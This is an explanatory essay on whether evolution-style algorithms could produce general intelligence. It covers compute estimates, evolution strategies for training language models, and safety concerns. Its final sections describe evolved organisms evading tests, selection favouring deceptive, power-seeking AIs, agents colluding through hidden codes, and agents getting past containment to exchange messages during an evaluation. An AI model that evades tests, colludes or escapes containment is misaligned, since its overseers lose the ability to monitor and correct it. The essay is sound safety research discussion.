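The choice of algorithm is a poor predictor of whether a network's internal structure will be orderly or tangled. NEAT produced the orderly skull network when people bred pictures without a fixed target. When Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks that reproduced existing Picbreeder images, the networks in successful runs had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Gradient descent produced a tangled skull network in one set-up and a much tidier one in another.

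Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters most. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so later features built on existing symmetry. Nothing makes a network trained directly on the finished skull learn symmetry first, so it may learn each half separately. The family trees fit this explanation. But Picbreeder also started with tiny networks and added parts slowly, and people tend to like symmetrical pictures, so their choices may have selected for regularity directly.

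In an experiment by Earle and colleagues, a model bred networks that could help separate these causes. If sweeping their weights gave results as orderly as in the human-bred networks, human taste could hardly be the main reason for that order.

Spare capacity seems to make agents harder to understand. When Lehman and Stanley added unused neurons to the bred networks and retrained them, forgetting increased with every addition, which suggests that training used the extra neurons for new, disconnected shortcuts. When Kottur and colleagues limited agents to a small vocabulary, the agents developed separate words, which made their language easier to understand. Because the evolved driver was limited to ten patches, it was possible to see what it relied on.

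Whether a logic diagram can fully explain an evolved circuit depends on the medium in which the circuit was scored. If Thompson had scored his circuits in a simulator of ideal logic gates, none could have relied on a stray charge in the silicon, and the logic diagram would have been a complete explanation. But he could not have evolved the circuit he got, because it does not work in simulation. As a compromise, he proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. Evolution could then still use the physics of silicon, but only the effects that all ten chips had in common.

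## Could this approach produce general intelligence, and what would be the risks?

Thompson's genetic algorithm took two to three weeks to produce a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Natural evolution, with far more time and material, produced the human brain. Some researchers think a suitable algorithm could similarly produce general intelligence in a computer, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as people across a wide range of tasks.

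### The case for it

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two routes to general intelligence. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and then somebody has to combine dozens or hundreds of them in one machine. On the other route, researchers write an "AI-generating algorithm" that starts from something simple and learns as much as possible by itself. Such an algorithm would have to design network architectures and learning methods, and create environments for the networks to learn in. Clune considers creating the environments the hardest of these tasks. His group first attempted it with POET, which evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that walk them.

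Clune favoured this route for two main reasons. The first was the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then designed the visual features by hand and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything, which worked better. Clune expected the design of learning systems to go the same way. The second reason was that Darwinian evolution had already produced general intelligence, which made this "the only approach that we are certain can work". He thought it more likely than the manual route to produce general intelligence first, partly because it could easily use ever more computing power, but he was very unsure.

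Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a superhuman system would have to make discoveries that people have not made. They doubt that training on ever larger collections of human data will produce such a system. They say it would have to be open-ended, by which they mean that it keeps producing things that human observers find both novel and learnable.

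Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But it could only play Go. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a three-dimensional world, acquired a much wider range of skills. After about a month of training, it began to acquire fewer new skills, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limits of the tasks and the size of the network. They expect more from combining open-ended search with foundation models, which already contain much knowledge about what people find interesting.

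A superhuman system would be open-ended almost by definition, but the process that creates it need not be. Ordinary training could produce a system that starts making discoveries only afterward. Open-endedness in this sense also does not require evolution. AlphaGo, for example, improved through self-play and reinforcement learning.

### What human evolution can and cannot tell us

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, examine two versions of the argument that human evolution shows artificial intelligence to be feasible. In the first, evolution's success suggests that creating intelligence is not too hard for engineers, whatever method they use. In the second, engineers succeed by running evolution again on fast computers. Both assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce.

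Our own existence is poor evidence that evolution is likely to produce intelligence. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. They would find the same if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an observer selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to observe them.

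How much the effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and 1,000 people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the people who exist. Your room number was certain to be ten or lower after heads, but had only a 1% chance of being so after tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, or about 99%.
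- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for there being many people. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you learn your room number. The two factors cancel, and heads is 50% likely.

The first rule doesn't settle how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all observers come from planets where it did, however rare such planets are. The second rule favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10^1000, which no biological evidence could outweigh. Anyone who accepts the second rule and gives any initial probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that they exist. It seems unwise to base a technology forecast on such a rule, so the remaining evidence is the biological record.

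Part of that record suggests that evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not absurdly improbable. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use independently of our line. Crows and elephants, which share more recent ancestors with us, also became clever separately. These cases count as evidence because the selection effect guarantees intelligence only in the observers' own ancestry. We can learn much less from them about the origin of the first nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or about the last stretch from clever animals to humans.

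The timing also helps. Suppose intelligence required n "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that complete all of them in time, the proportion that finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is roughly fⁿ. If the Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, f is 0.8:

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
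|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

If evolving intelligence had required dozens of hard steps, humans would have been very lucky to appear this early. But the formula puts no limit on how improbable any one step was, so a single step could make intelligence arbitrarily rare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but doesn't rule out that it was exceedingly hard.

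### How much computing did evolution do?

Even if humans did not need much luck, repeating evolution might take too much computing power. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the amount as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. She counted the arithmetic operations needed to match all the nervous systems that have existed since the first neurons:

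total = time × animals alive at once × operations per second per animal

= 10^16 seconds × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations

The figure for animals assumes that our typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra's forecast spread the requirement over many orders of magnitude, mostly below 10^41, and she gave about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than this approach predicts.

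Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They assumed that about 10^25 existed at any one time and estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The low end seems to be a mistake, because the least demanding neuron model they describe needs about one operation per second for each neuron. That gives 10^34 operations per second and a total of 3 × 10^41, close to Cotra's figure.

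For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Cotra's total is about 200 trillion times as large.

The gap matters only if AI developers have to be as wasteful as nature, and so far they have not been. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft players, although on Cotra's figures its training took less computing than evolution did in one second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Natural selection favoured intelligence only where it helped animals to reproduce, and much of its power went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid a lot of this waste, but do not know whether that would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

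The total is not a safe upper limit either. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that it omits the computation needed to simulate the environment, including weather, bodies and predators. No one knows how much detail the simulation would need, and an artificial world designed to reward reasoning might need very little. The selection effect is a further problem, because if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, one planet's worth of computing would usually not be enough to produce it again.

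More money and computing power would not solve the problem of how to design the simulated world. Such worlds have tended to stall long before they ran out of computing time, and researchers would still not know which conditions kept life on Earth evolving.

### What has worked instead

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models. Their developers train them by gradient descent, first on enormous amounts of human writing and then largely by reinforcement learning.

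This fits neither of Clune's routes well. A few building blocks worked much better at a larger scale, so developers did not have to combine hundreds of them, as Clune had feared. But people still chose those blocks and the training methods, and the models did not start from nothing. They learned from human writing, which contains the results of both biological and cultural evolution, so they could skip most of the process that produced those results. The success of natural evolution was not evidence that such a shortcut would work.

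Evolution has so far played a supporting role. AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training, and some coding agents rewrite their own code while the underlying model stays fixed. These agents may continue the trend towards automated design that Clune described, but they rely on models trained by gradient descent.

### Can evolution train large models?

In 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported that an evolution strategy, which shifts a model's weights towards random alterations that score well, produced better results than reinforcement learning for all seven language models they tested on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The largest Qwen model they tested, which has seven billion weights, scored 66.8% with the evolution strategy and 55.1% with reinforcement learning. The researchers used the same settings for every evolutionary run, but searched for good reinforcement learning settings separately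 for each model.

The method also saves memory, because the computer doesn't need to store the information that gradient descent uses to trace errors back through the network. It can also regenerate each random alteration from a single starting number instead of storing it.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same evolution strategy and another team's implementation of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that do better than the group's average. The table shows the Countdown scores from both studies for the two models that both tested, using the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO results.

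| Model | Team | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the teams reported similar results for evolution but very different results for GRPO. Much of evolution's original advantage may therefore reflect how well each team got reinforcement learning to work. Abdi and colleagues also tested the methods on three sets of mathematical problems, where GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points.

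They also found that evolution damaged a model's existing abilities. While training the Qwen model on Countdown, they repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue. With evolution, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, evolution had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, which had left around 95% of them practically unchanged.

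A likely reason is that each random alteration changes every weight, but only a tiny part of the change is relevant to the task. Averaging over 30 copies leaves most of the irrelevant change in place, and it accumulates with every update. A larger population should reduce this noise. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that 30 copies was a small population, and that a single test of older skills gives an incomplete picture.

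Much larger populations are now practical. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, replace each full grid of random changes with the product of two narrow ones:

E = (1/√r) · A · Bᵀ

Here A and B have only r columns each. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 1, the computer needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of about 16.8 million. The differences between copies are simple, but adding up many of them can still produce a complex update. For models with billions of weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times as fast as the ordinary method.

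With this technique, the team trained a small language model from scratch without gradients, using a population of up to 1,048,576. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each character of new text, compared with 3.58 for a gradient-trained model with the same number of layers (lower is better). But evolution took about 180 times as much processor time, and the two models had different architectures. The gradient-trained model used a basic form of gradient descent, so the comparison does not show how evolution would compare with the best current methods.

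The results were more practical for models already trained on text. A 14-billion-parameter model improved its score from 13% to 30% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition after 12 hours on 32 processors. The team did not compare this with GRPO, which needed too much memory at that size.

Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, as a network gets larger, the update from an evolution strategy approaches the ordinary gradient, provided the random alterations are small enough. This limits what can be concluded about evolution from these successes, because the method is then a noisy way of doing gradient descent without calculating gradients. It is useful where no gradient exists or memory is limited. However, it does not bring the variety of Picbreeder or a population of competing agents to large models, because each round merges the whole population into one new centre.

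### Can a search be both creative and safe?

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People run an open-ended search because it finds things they did not foresee, so they cannot list in advance everything it should avoid. Tighter restrictions may also exclude the discoveries they hoped for. Clune (2019) writes that an AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a complex machine that nobody understands.

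But unforeseen results aren't necessarily dangerous. Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking, which did no harm because they were simulated. Researchers can run the search in a simulation, examine the results and discard any that look harmful.

This defence depends on a reliable examination, and Ofria's organisms passed theirs by not copying themselves while being tested. That test was part of the selection process. A test that researchers keep out of the search and use only once, on the finished product, puts far less pressure on the population to evolve a way around it. Researchers gradually lose that protection if they keep fixing failures and running the search again.

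In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue that systems that keep producing new things on their own are especially hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control. If an agent keeps changing after its release, past safety tests apply only to earlier versions of it. Developers could freeze a copy, test it and release only that, but they would give up the continuing adaptation that made the system attractive, and competitors might still release agents that keep adapting.

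Another objection is that no existing system is open-ended enough for the problem to arise, since even AdA levelled off after a month. This suggests the problem will arise later, and is perhaps a reason to work on it now, while the systems are still easy to study.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a successful open-ended system could make discoveries that people can't follow. A person who forgets the early steps in a long series of discoveries can no longer learn from the later ones, while an AI with a better memory could still make sense of them. Hughes and colleagues therefore want to give human observers priority when it comes to safety, and to steer open-ended systems towards knowledge that people can understand. Such steering would presumably slow the systems down.

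### Would selection favour selfish systems?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's argument to the market for AI, where systems vary, developers carry features over from one version to the next, and some systems spread more widely than others. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power, even if nobody wants that outcome.

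The best objection to the worry that evolution would produce selfish, deceptive agents is that developers choose which agents to copy. Dog breeders produced animals that are mostly friendly to people, and AI companies can likewise discard a model that lies. Floreano's robot experiments support this objection, because only one of the four set-ups produced deceptive signals. The selfishness came from the selection rule, which the researchers could change.

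Hendrycks's argument is stronger for the market as a whole, where no one controls selection the way a company does among its own models. If customers prefer an agent that flatters them or cuts corners unnoticed, a company that removes those habits may lose sales to one that does not. Laws and common standards can change what is profitable, and Hendrycks himself recommends institutions that encourage cooperation.

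Even a strongly favoured trait needs several generations to spread. AI companies release major models perhaps a few times a year and retrain many of them extensively, so unless a harmful trait had a large advantage, it would spread slowly and regulators would have some time to react. Coding agents that copy and rewrite themselves could go through many generations in a week, leaving regulators much less time.

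### Groups of agents and the limits of containment

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) classifies what can go wrong when many advanced agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude against the people they are supposed to serve. The paper lists selection pressure as one of seven conditions that make such failures more likely.

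Simple populations already show miscoordination and conflict. Separately trained agents choose different levers even though they have the same goal, and competing robots conceal food from one another. Collusion is harder to study because agents that colluded successfully might leave little trace, and if they invented a code, their messages would be hard to read.

A classification of risks does not show how likely each one is, and the experiments behind it often exclude remedies that exist in practice. For example, the agents in the lever game could not talk. Populations that kept learning after they met came to understand each other, and companies can agree on a common protocol before their agents meet. Collusion probably deserves the most concern, because better communication makes it easier.

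Containment is a good safeguard for most of the experiments in this field. A simulated walker with a few thousand weights can exploit its physics engine but cannot act outside it. Researchers can still overlook a connection to the outside, as Bird and Layzell did when their evolved circuits picked up radio signals. Containment becomes less reliable when agents can write code and use a network. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation, although nobody had evolved those agents. An evolved population with the same tools would need at least as strong a barrier, and selection would favour any member that scored better by getting past it.
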